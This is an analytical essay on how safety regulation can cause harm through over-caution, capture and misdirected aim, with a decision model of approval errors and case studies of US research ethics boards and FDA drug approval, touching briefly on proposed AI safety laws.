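# Who regulates the regulators: keeping safety regulation on critical risks and limiting the harm and delay it causes

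## What it means for a safety regulator to do harm

A safety regulator is any rule, body or device whose job is to reduce the harmful effects of another activity or technology. Fuses and insulation do this for household electricity, drug agencies do it for medicines, and governments have begun to write laws that would do it for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Regulators also have side effects. They cost money and take time, they can keep useful things from people who need them, and the firms they oversee can use them for private gain. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied these side effects for decades, mostly those of government agencies.

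Justin Shovelain's essay *Safety regulators* (2020) defines a safety regulator as a capacity that helps control other capacities and so limits their downsides, where a "capacity" is any technology, resource or plan that changes the world. His example is electricity. At first people could not generate it. Then they could make sparks but didn't know what to do with them, later they could wire houses but with occasional fires and electrocutions, and finally insulation and fuses removed most of the danger. The damage comes in the two middle stages, and for a powerful enough technology it could outweigh everything gained later. Shovelain therefore advises introducing a capacity once it is "unlocked", meaning available, safe and beneficial in the circumstances, and otherwise building its regulator first or turning to something else.

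A regulator is also a capacity, so it may have downsides and may need another regulator before anyone can safely introduce it. Shovelain mentions this only in a parenthesis. He discusses other limits, for example that his procedure forbids temporary harm that would lead to benefits later, and that a capacity that is safe today may become unsafe once other capacities are introduced.

A reader replying to *Safety regulators* raised a weak point by asking what would make regulators address only the critical risks if they are part of the technology from the start. A critical risk is a risk of harm so large or irreversible that it cannot be corrected afterwards. The reader argued that people ordinarily learn what to guard against from the pain of a technology's middle stages, as when wires start fires and people then add fuses. The worst problems get attention, and the lesser ones don't cause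 delays. The reader doubted that learning from pain works for critical risks.

A long record without disasters does little to distinguish a remote danger from a serious one. If a product kills one user in 10,000 each year and a million people use it, about a hundred die in the first year, which gives the regulator evidence of the danger. But if a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year, there is about a 95% chance that fifty years will pass without one. If the annual chance were ten times higher, the chance of fifty quiet years would still be about 60%. A clean record also cannot show whether the precautions worked or were never necessary.

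Lawmakers who act before the evidence is available also have a knowledge problem. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures cannot gather the detailed, local and changing information that good rules for a new technology require, so they fix the rules before it is clear what the rules should address. He would rely mostly on general law, such as compensation for injury. That is reasonable for frequent harms but looks weak for a catastrophe, since a court awards compensation after the event and no firm could pay for the damage.

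### Two errors and a decision rule

A regulator that must permit or forbid something can approve what does more harm than good (a false approval), or block or delay what would have done more good than harm (a false rejection). Writers on drug regulation usually call these Type I and Type II errors. With the same evidence, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on factory quality control, shows that as the penalty for a false approval grows relative to the penalty for a false rejection, more good manufacturing processes are rejected, especially those close to the threshold.

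How strict to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss H if it is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. Rejection is worth zero. Approval has the expected value

(1 − p)B − pH

which is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

Suppose next that the regulator counts forgone benefits at only a fraction w of their true value. *Drug Evaluations*, a paper on American drug testing, makes roughly this charge against the US system, which in its account guards heavily against false approvals and pays little attention to false rejections. Such a regulator approves only when

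p < wB / (wB + H).

| Benefit B | Loss H | Weight w on benefits | Approves when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 1 | 20% |
| 25 | 100 | 0.1 | about 2.4% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 1 | about 0.25% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0.025% |

If a safe product brings a benefit of B = 25 units of welfare and a harmful one does H = 100 units of harm, a regulator that weighs benefits and harms equally approves any product with less than a 20% chance of being harmful. A regulator that gives benefits a tenth of their weight approves only products with less than about a 2.4% chance, so it wrongly blocks those between the two thresholds. Each time it rejects a product with a 10% chance of being harmful, the public loses 12.5 units of welfare on average.

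If H rises to 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.25%, even when the regulator gives benefits full weight. A regulator can then be nearly ten times stricter than the biased one with H = 100 without making a mistake. Over-caution, a regulator's habit of accepting many false rejections to avoid a few false approvals, is a fault only when the stakes don't warrant it, so strictness alone doesn't show whether a regulator is at fault.

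Among other simplifications, the rule requires knowing p, which for new technologies is often a guess. With H = 10,000, an assessor who puts p at 0.1% approves and expects a gain of about 15, but if p is actually 1%, the expected result is a loss of about 75. With H = 100, the same error does no damage, because approval is the right decision at either value of p.

Regulators can compare worst cases without estimating p, the probability that a new treatment is good. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) sets out an example of Charles Manski's with an established treatment and a new one. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly refusing it. A wrong adoption shortens patients' lives by two-thirds of a year on average, and a wrong refusal shortens them by four years. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives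 an expected loss of 1/30 of a year if the old treatment is better, and 4/5 of a year if the new one is. Swapping the two error rates changes these losses to 2/15 and 1/5, which reduces the worst case by three-quarters. The same method favors a stricter test when wrongly approving a treatment would cause the larger loss.

The size of H depends in turn on whether anyone can stop the harm once it begins. When a faulty product reaches the public, people notice the injuries and withdraw it, which limits the loss. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that false rejections need special vigilance because they do not correct themselves in this way. A drug that nobody may take produces no record of the patients it would have saved. The argument seems right for most medicines, but it fails for critical risks, where a false approval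 does not correct itself either.

A regulator can also do harm by testing too slowly. The rule allows only approval or rejection, but a regulator can usually wait and test. Suppose a test would settle whether the product is harmful, and waiting for the result reduces the benefit by d. Testing first is better than immediate approval when p is above d/(d + H). With H = 100 and d = 5, that limit is about 4.8%, so the product with a 10% chance of harm should be tested. Testing it has an expected value of 18, compared with 12.5 for immediate approval. If the test takes so long that d reaches 15, the expected value of testing falls to 9, and the public would be better off without the test.

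### Blame and the ratchet

In *Who regulates the regulators?* (2023), an essay in the Roots of Progress newsletter, Jason Crawford argues that incentives lead regulators to give benefits too little weight. People blame regulators for anything that goes wrong but not for slowing or preventing progress, and give them no credit for approving the things that bring it. Crawford writes that "No one regulates the regulators" and that everything pushes them towards stringency.

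Drug makers are partly responsible for the silence about wrongful rejections. *Regulation* (2016), a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes these rejections as a non-event in the media and adds that drug makers hesitate to complain because they fear antagonising the FDA or alarming investors.

Crawford infers a ratchet from these incentives: rules tighten after each disaster or lawsuit and seldom loosen, because loosening them looks like not caring about safety. After something very bad happens, the authorities set up a system of review and approval, which forbids an activity until an official body permits it. This works for a time. Then something bad happens despite the reviews, everyone decides they were too lax, and the reviewers become stricter. After enough repetitions, the reviewers overreach. Crawford finds this pattern in research ethics boards, drug approval,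 environmental review and nuclear licensing, and also inside large companies. He cites a former Google employee's complaint that a minor change to a minor product needed more than fifteen approvals. But a slow company may eventually lose its customers to a faster one, while an agency's only competitors are in other countries.

This gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Taken literally, the incentives imply w = 0, and a regulator with w = 0 would approve nothing that carried any risk. Real agencies approve things all the time, so applicants, legislators or the officials' own sense of duty must be pushing the other way. Crawford's cases are also all cases of overreach, though he names building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences as rules that seem to have made people safer without stifling the activities they cover. A theory of incentives should explain these exceptions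 too, which his does not yet do.

### Capture

Over-caution can hurt an entire industry and its customers. Regulatory capture, by contrast, benefits a regulated industry or another special interest by steering a regulator or its rules towards that group's interests and away from the public's.

The standard starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and governments supply. The state has the power to coerce, which private firms lack, and an industry may want four things from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like margarine suppressed) and price-fixing. An industry usually prefers entry control to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. The Civil Aeronautics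 Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. "As a rule," Stigler concluded, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its advantage. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

Stigler's example was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (because trucks competed poorly over distance) and where roads were good. A regression across the states supported this for four-wheel trucks and explained about half of the variation in limits. For six-wheel trucks it explained a quarter, and road quality had a t value of only 1.15, below the usual threshold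 for significance, though Stigler describes all three variables as significant. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one could carry 14,000.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference. Almost any rule leaves someone richer, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. A firm may also gain by coincidence, through official error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. To prove capture, they want three things together:

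- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Stigler called the railways' part in the Texas truck weight limit incontrovertible, but his evidence is how the rule was written. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of what the railways did. They find evidence of industry action and intent elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a proven American case of capture. They accept that so high a standard will miss some real capture.

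The model in Carpenter and Ting, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), illustrates how looking at who benefits from a regulator's decisions can mislead. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before it applies for approval. When the experiments are short, false approvals are more likely for large firms, which can experiment more cheaply, and false rejections are concentrated among small firms. When the experiments are long, the pattern reverses. Someone who saw only the short-experiment case might well suspect that large firms had captured the regulator, but the difference comes from the firms' different experiment costs.

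Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the value of regulation but leave the public better off than it would be with none, and strong when the public would gain from abolishing or wholly replacing the regime. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned this kind, whereas Stigler worried about barriers to entry. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, points out that a safety rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms, which bear its fixed costs more easily; evidence that a rule favours them therefore does not settle whether to keep it.

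*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of how an industry gets public support for a rule that serves it. Yandle had gone into government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industries under costly rules were afraid he would succeed in removing them. His explanation takes its name from laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want them because they shut down the competition. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

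Regulators can impose wasteful rules even when nobody lobbies for them. Yandle thought that regulators are drawn to simple, uniform rules because they want to minimise their own burden from making mistakes, enforcing rules and displeasing legislators. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money.

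Yandle expected reform to be rare because each rule comes from a political bargain that is hard to reach. But airline, trucking and telephone regulation was loosened, and he attributed this to new technology, energy prices and population shifts, which changed what the regulated firms wanted. Those rules governed prices and entry more than safety, so loosening them is only weak evidence against Crawford's ratchet.

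The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI, applies Yandle's scheme to AI safety laws. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists, many of them sincere, and large developers are the bootleggers, who face hard competition and could use costly rules to burden smaller rivals. R Street establishes a motive but doesn't identify a rule that large developers turned against the public interest, or how they did it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is only a reason to look for capture. The same companies also have an obvious motive to weaken rules.

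### Over-caution, capture and aim at the wrong risk

A regulator that weighs benefits fairly and keeps the industry at a distance can still do harm by aiming at the wrong risk. *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013) collects examples. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government tightened airport screening, and the added trouble led about 6% of passengers to drive instead, which is nearly nine times as deadly per mile as flying. Research that Abdukadirov cites links more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002 to the switch.

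His other main case, airbags, counts less heavily against regulators than he claims. US regulators promoted airbags based on crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. Later studies found that airbags cut deaths by 24% among adults but raised them by 34% among children under ten. By the regulator's count, airbags had saved at least 1,664 people by 1996 and fatally injured at least 32 children. On those totals the rule did far more good than harm, but the regulator had overlooked a risk that a child-sized dummy might have revealed, and it didn't amend the rule until 1997.

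Abdukadirov blames narrow missions, budgets that favour writing new rules over reviewing old ones, and a reluctance to do analysis that would force unpleasant choices. The knowledge problem is another cause. Frequent harms attract rules because they produce victims, statistics and complaints. A catastrophe that has never happened produces none of these, so the same agency can be too strict about small risks and too lax about the critical one.

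In the decision rule, an over-cautious regulator sets w too low. A captured regulator counts the industry's gains and losses instead of the public's when it estimates B and H. A regulator focused on the wrong risk has left something out of H, or has measured p for a hazard that matters less. These three failures can look the same from outside. If a small firm's product has waited years for permission, the cause may be officials who fear blame, a test that a larger rival lobbied for, or a test for a danger the product does not pose.

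The remedies differ and can work against each other. Making officials answer for delay raises w, which is what an over-cautious agency needs. In an agency that its industry has already made lenient, the same reform would speed up false approvals. In an agency that tests for the wrong hazard, it would speed up the test without correcting it.

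## Research ethics boards

In the United States, a scientist usually needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB) to experiment on people, and sometimes even to give them a questionnaire. An IRB is a committee of scientists and lay people, usually part of the university or hospital where the research takes place. According to *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a board approves each study before it begins, reviews changes and reports of harm while it runs, and reviews the study again at least once a year.

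The amount of review depends on the risk. According to IFP, a think tank that wants to reform the boards, certain kinds of minimal-risk study are exempt after an administrative check, and other minimal-risk studies get an expedited review. Riskier work, including every trial of a treatment, goes to a meeting of the full board.

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 after the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers with the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with untreated syphilis between 1932 and 1972. The researchers told the men they had "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin once it had proved an effective cure, as the sociologist Sarah Babb recounts in *Regulating Human Research*. The act led to regulations that require boards to review federally funded research. It also created a commission, which told researchers in its Belmont Report to minimise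 risk, weigh it against the benefits, obtain informed consent and choose subjects fairly.

*Victims in Our Own Minds?* (Stark, 2007) traces research ethics boards to a 1966 policy of the US Surgeon General. Government lawyers wanted universities to take responsibility for the treatment of research subjects. They also wanted to protect people's right to refuse, even when everyone considered the research harmless, and a count of lives saved does not include that right.

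### How volunteers became compliance offices

Until the late 1990s, Babb writes, an unpaid professor typically ran the board with the help of one clerical worker. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a popular account of what changed. It is a review of *From Oversight to Overkill* by Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's board. In 1998, Alexander writes, a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Congress berated Gary Ellis, head of the federal Office for Protection from Research Risks, and he shut down research at Hopkins and then at about a dozen other centres.

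The date and the order of events are both wrong. Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's magazine, reports that Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, died on 2 June 2001, about a month after inhaling the drug hexamethonium. Regulators suspended research at Hopkins on 19 July. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2001) confirms that date in a letter to the university. OHRP had by then replaced the office Ellis ran.

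The crackdown had begun three years before Roche died. In June 1998 the Inspector General warned that the boards' effectiveness was in jeopardy. Ellis's office had made only one on-site investigation in the previous fourteen months. It made ten in the next twenty-two and required seven institutions to suspend some or all of their federally funded research. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999) lists the early suspensions at Rush Presbyterian in Chicago in autumn 1998, the West Los Angeles veterans' hospital in March 1999 and Duke University in May. Duke's suspension sent "shock waves throughout the research community", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

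At Duke and Hopkins, regulators pursued both real failures of review and clerical ones. Alexander calls many of the infractions trivial and says Duke's offence was failing to document whether enough members attended meetings. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reports more serious faults. The university's director of grants and contracts sat on the board, which was a conflict of interest, and the board did not properly review studies already under way. In a letter on Hopkins, OHRP found that a board had approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, although the chair had said "I wish we had an oncologist here". OHRP also objected to minutes that recorded votes as "unanimous" without giving a count.

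Some of the halts were short. Duke Health announced that research could resume within days. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the Hopkins suspension covered 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 people, but regulators reinstated most of the studies three days later, under conditions. But VCU News (2000) reports that regulators suspended all human research at Virginia Commonwealth University in January 2000 and did not lift their restrictions until that December.

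Universities reacted by hiring staff to run their boards. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey that Babb cites had at least three full-time staff in their IRB office, and the median board at an academic medical centre cost $781,224 a year. Babb argues that universities hired professionals because they are better than volunteers at proving compliance to the government. OHRP had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards and no power to set ethical precedents, so its audits mainly checked whether a board could prove it had followed the required procedure.

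As well as more enforcement, the Inspector General recommended more flexible rules in 1998, because boards were spending too much attention on reviews of doubtful protective value. By 2000 the rules had changed little. Seventeen federal agencies share the main regulation, known as the Common Rule, and all of them must agree to any change, whereas one office could step up inspections alone. Blame was therefore not the only reason that oversight was easier to tighten than to loosen.

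Enforcement later fell, but the compliance offices remained. In *Outrage of the Month*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more enforcement, counts 195 investigations from 487 allegations in 2000–2003 but only 22 from 456 in 2012–2015.

### Two delayed studies

Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, helped develop intensive care checklists with items such as washing hands before a procedure. When he had nurses remind doctors to follow them, his unit saved about eight lives a year. He then tested the method in hospitals across Michigan. According to Astral Codex Ten, which follows Whitney's book, the Hopkins board exempted the study from certain privacy rules because it used no personal patient data. OHRP disagreed and halted the study. To let it restart, OHRP required consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, and separate approval from a board at each hospital. Most of the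 patients were unconscious, and some of the hospitals had no board. OHRP relented after the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande took the case to journalists and politicians.

The delay lasted six months. Alexander reports that the study saved about 1,500 lives in all, but says nobody knows how many people died because of the halt. Early results suggested that the checklist saved tens to hundreds of lives each month, so six months without it might have led to anywhere from about a hundred to more than a thousand deaths. This estimate assumes that the wards stopped using the checklist. A hospital does not need a board's permission to follow a checklist outside a study, and if the nurses kept using it while the researchers stopped collecting data, the halt caused deaths only by delaying its adoption at other hospitals.

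The heart-attack trial, ISIS-2, ran in sixteen countries in the 1980s and tested aspirin combined with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Doctors could already give or withhold the combination without approval, and needed approval only if they wanted to find out which was better. British regulators told doctors to ask for consent and use their common sense. Harvard's board required a four-page consent form that listed, among other risks, that the aspirin might taste bad, and patients had to sign it while having a heart attack. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients a hundred times more slowly than Britain. Alexander says the slow recruitment delayed the trial by six months and caused about 6,000 deaths, since the treatment turned out to cut heart-attack deaths almost by half.

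This kind of estimate multiplies the length of the delay by the rate at which the treatment saves lives, so 6,000 deaths from a six-month delay implies 12,000 lives saved a year. The total depends mainly on how many more patients eventually get the treatment because of the trial. If half of the patients counted would have received it anyway, the estimate falls to 3,000 deaths. How quickly doctors adopt the treatment has little effect, because pushing the whole process back by six months leads to the same total. The estimate also attributes the whole gap in recruitment to the consent form.

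Such figures overstate the harm of delay when people use them to judge the system, because they come from treatments that turned out to work. The board could not have known that in advance. A fair average would also include delayed trials of treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful, where the delay did little damage.

The form also seems to have informed people poorly. Louis Lasagna and Lynn Epstein gave volunteers consent forms of three lengths for a hypothetical procedure, all shorter than the one in ISIS-2. Those with the short form scored twice as well on a comprehension test as those with the longer form, and they more often noticed when their own medical history made the procedure dangerous.

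### Alexander's estimate

Alexander concludes that the boards save "a tiny handful of people per year" while delays kill 10,000 to 100,000 Americans, though he has low confidence in the death toll. He puts the financial cost at $1.6 billion, of which $100 million goes to running the boards and $1.5 billion to added study costs. This hardly affects the result, because at about $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, $1.6 billion is equivalent to 160 lives.

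The argument rests mainly on deaths. His review gives a toll for Australian cancer trials, for ISIS-2, for COVID-19 challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers) and for a ventilator study that OHRP stopped for about a year. The table spreads the one-off losses over 25 years and uses a middling value where he gives only a rough magnitude.

| Source of deaths | Alexander's figure | Deaths per year |
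|---|---|---|
| Australian cancer trials | 60 a year | about 800, scaled to the US population |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | "tens of thousands", taken as 50,000 | 2,000 |
| ISIS-2 | 6,000 | 240 |
| Ventilator study | "thousands", taken as 5,000 | 200 |

The total is about 3,200 lives a year, roughly a third of the low end of Alexander's range and a thirtieth of the high end. The rest depends on delayed studies that nobody has counted. There may well be many, but the review gives no way to tell whether the delays cause 1,000 deaths a year or 90,000. Challenge trials make up more than half of the total, and Alexander doesn't show that review boards, rather than governments or vaccine makers, stopped them.

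ISIS-2 also fits badly with Whitney's proposal to return to the system as it was before 1998. He regards the years from 1974 to 1998 as something of a golden age, but the Harvard board demanded its four-page form during those years.

The estimate of the boards' benefits has a worse problem. Whitney found five people who died unexpectedly in research over 25 years, and no real evidence that such deaths were more common before the crackdown. But these five died while the boards were operating, so their deaths are ones the boards failed to prevent, and they are little help in estimating how many people the boards saved. At most, an unchanged death rate suggests that the extra strictness after 1998 achieved little. Alexander compares that small benefit with the cost of the whole system, including the part that existed before 1998.

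Even so, the boards would need to prevent a great many deaths to offset the ones their delays cause. Suppose delays cause 1,000 deaths a year, a tenth of his lower figure. If the Tuskegee study had killed all 399 of the men with syphilis, boards would have to stop two or three studies that deadly every year to prevent as many deaths. That seems unlikely, so he is probably right that boards cause more deaths than they prevent, though his evidence doesn't support the size of his estimate.

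### What the boards prevent

A study that a board rejects as abusive produces no victims and no headlines. Whitney told readers of the review on Astral Codex Ten that there is no national database of rejected proposals, that he knows of no board that tracks how many it refused as abusive, and that the subject is "a largely data-free zone". The HHS Office of Inspector General's *IRBs* had already reported in June 1998 that boards rarely investigated how well they were accomplishing their mission.

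A steady rejection rate is not enough to show that a board is still stopping real abuses, since it could also come from a board that has run out of them. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which mock boards judged invented proposals. As the experimenters reduced the share of unethical proposals, the reviewers kept flagging the same percentage, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical.

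The evidence of harm is selective too. Stark, who observed boards at work, points out that researchers tell each other horror stories about boards but have no story to tell when a board works smoothly. One medical researcher who responded to Alexander's review submits a project to a board about once a month and has never had one rejected. Another described a hospital whose board took six months longer than most sites to approve a liver study, yet the slow review did not make the patients safer. When the board later learned that the lead doctor there had left patients' liver tests unread for months, it merely acknowledged the report. The Hopkins boards also made a false approval. Federal investigators faulted them for reviewing the design of Roche's study inadequately and failing to monitor it.

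### Remedies

The revised Common Rule, in effect since January 2019, frees some low-risk work, such as certain questionnaire studies, from many requirements. Exemptions help less than they might because universities' own offices usually decide which studies qualify. IFP describes a study of stored tissue samples that took two and a half years to get approval. An independent board that later saw the protocol said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the decision would have taken about a week and cost $1,105. The legal scholar Malcolm Feeley would let researchers decide whether their own work is exempt, just as people with low incomes decide whether they need to file a tax return. Stark objects to the comparison because risk, unlike income, is not a number.

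Somewhat better evidence supports single-board review. Boards develop their own precedents, so a study at twenty hospitals could once face twenty sets of demands. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required a single board for the multi-site studies it pays for. In INVESTED, an influenza vaccine trial that piloted the arrangement, hospitals that accepted the central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at those that did not. They also reported higher initial costs, and some repeated parts of the review locally. These results come from one trial and don't show how well review protected participants. Under a single board, a mistaken approval applies at every site.

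Publishing boards' decisions would address the lack of data most directly. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) argues that publication would make boards more consistent and let researchers study them. Maryland already requires boards to show their final minutes to anyone who asks, within thirty days and with confidential material removed. Researchers could look for an effect there, but no one seems to have evaluated the requirement.

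Morris and colleagues go further with ten principles they call the Mudd Code. Boards would open their deliberations to the public, sign their criticisms, finish reviews within three weeks and exempt any practice no riskier than daily life. A science advocate would attend every meeting. The yearly statistics they propose cover approval times and the numbers of approvals and revisions, so they would document the burden of review but not its benefit. Another principle would stop boards from re-examining science that other experts have already reviewed. OHRP criticised Hopkins in 2001 for much the same practice, after board chairs had repeatedly assumed a design was sound because a body such as the NIH had reviewed it.

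IFP wants federally funded researchers to be free to choose any qualified board, with the fee listed in the grant budget. Independent boards already handle much of the industry's work, and their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. However, a board paid by the people it reviews may compete by being lenient. IFP answers that failed federal audits would threaten such a board's business, and it asks for accreditation and more spot checks. OHRP has carried out so few audits that they would have to become much more common to deter leniency. IFP also says there is no evidence that university boards are ethically superior, but there is no evidence that independent boards are either. Sending both kinds of board the same protocols, some with serious flaws planted in them, would be a fairly cheap way to compare them.

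## Drug approval in the United States

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States, and some people now want to copy this arrangement for AI models. Under a 1906 law, the agency could at first act only after a drug was on sale, and mostly against false labels. Congress made it a gatekeeper in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster.

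In 1937 the company Massengill sold a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to Roots of Progress, FDA agents tracked down about 95% of what Massengill had made, and the full amount might have killed more than 4,000. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180 days.

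David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) describes two large gaps in the 1938 law. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, although it considered effectiveness informally when a drug was meant to save lives. It also had almost no control over experiments on people before a company applied to sell a drug.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked it in the United States because its maker had not tested it adequately. But the maker had already given more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients and had no legal duty to tell them that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

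Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and a former industry executive had told his committee that some expensive drugs did not work. Kefauver already had a bill, and the thalidomide disaster brought enough votes to pass it. The 1962 amendments required proof of effectiveness as well as safety, and ended automatic approval.

The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the main changes addressed effectiveness, although the thalidomide disaster had concerned safety, and that no published study it knows of shows drugs to be safer now than they were then. This criticism is only partly fair, because Americans had received thalidomide through loosely supervised human tests, and the amendments also made companies submit their plans for such tests to the FDA, which could stop or change them. The rules also required the subjects' consent.

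Applications for drug approval became far longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Applications were already getting longer before the new law, but they grew much faster afterwards. By 1976, according to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost about $24 million, ten to twenty times as much as in the early 1960s.

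### Peltzman's missing drugs

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, was the first serious attempt to measure what the 1962 law cost. Peltzman began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, close to the number before the law. The actual number was about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

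The equation was based on only fifteen annual observations, and new drugs became scarcer in other countries too, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. As a check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His projection gave a shortfall of 66% for the same years. The law therefore probably caused most of the decline, but perhaps not all of it.

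Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. Peltzman reasoned that if false advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have given up the bad drugs after trying them, and sales would have dropped. Sales hardly changed, with drugs introduced in 1960–62 averaging 8.3% of the prescriptions in their class after both one year and four. Their relative price fell slightly, and from this he estimated that buyers wasted $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them, compared with a true benefit of $43 million.

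This test works only if doctors learn from experience, and Seidman gives reasons to doubt that they do. Doctors don't pay for the drug or take it themselves, and without a large controlled experiment they can seldom tell whether it helped, so its sales may hold steady because doctors don't know whether it works.

Peltzman therefore also looked at expert opinion. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association's drug evaluations suggested might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper one. They made up 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs thus fell by half, but Peltzman did not count this as an improvement, because chance alone would produce so large a difference about 7% of the time. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA's review. The evidence is too thin to support that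 conclusion, because with so few drugs, a real improvement could easily have failed the usual test of statistical significance.

His better argument is that, in money terms, doubtful drugs offset only about a third of the benefit of new drugs, even on pessimistic assumptions, so removing them all would not have made up for losing so many good ones. He put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, then about $5 billion a year, but warned readers to treat this estimate as an order of magnitude. He also said the method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, so it leaves out both another drug like thalidomide, the critical risk the law was supposed to address, and another like penicillin.

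### The drug lag

Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose staff wanted to refute Peltzman, held hearings in 1973. FDA officials testified that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant fall. Nelson pressed him to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument also concerned drugs nobody had developed, but he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol.

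Practolol was an unlucky example of the harm caused by delay. It had fewer effects on the heart and lungs than the equivalent drug on the American market, so some patients with asthma who could not take that drug could take practolol. But Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged patients' eyes and caused other severe reactions, so American slowness prevented a mistaken approval.

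William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, had meanwhile done the comparison Nelson was asking for. He listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, examined the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. Britain had more drugs and got them sooner, and the additional side effects seemed small. Wardell thought that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. Peltzman concluded that Congress should repeal the 1962 amendments, whereas Wardell would have kept regulation but had regulators release drugs earlier and monitor them more closely afterwards.

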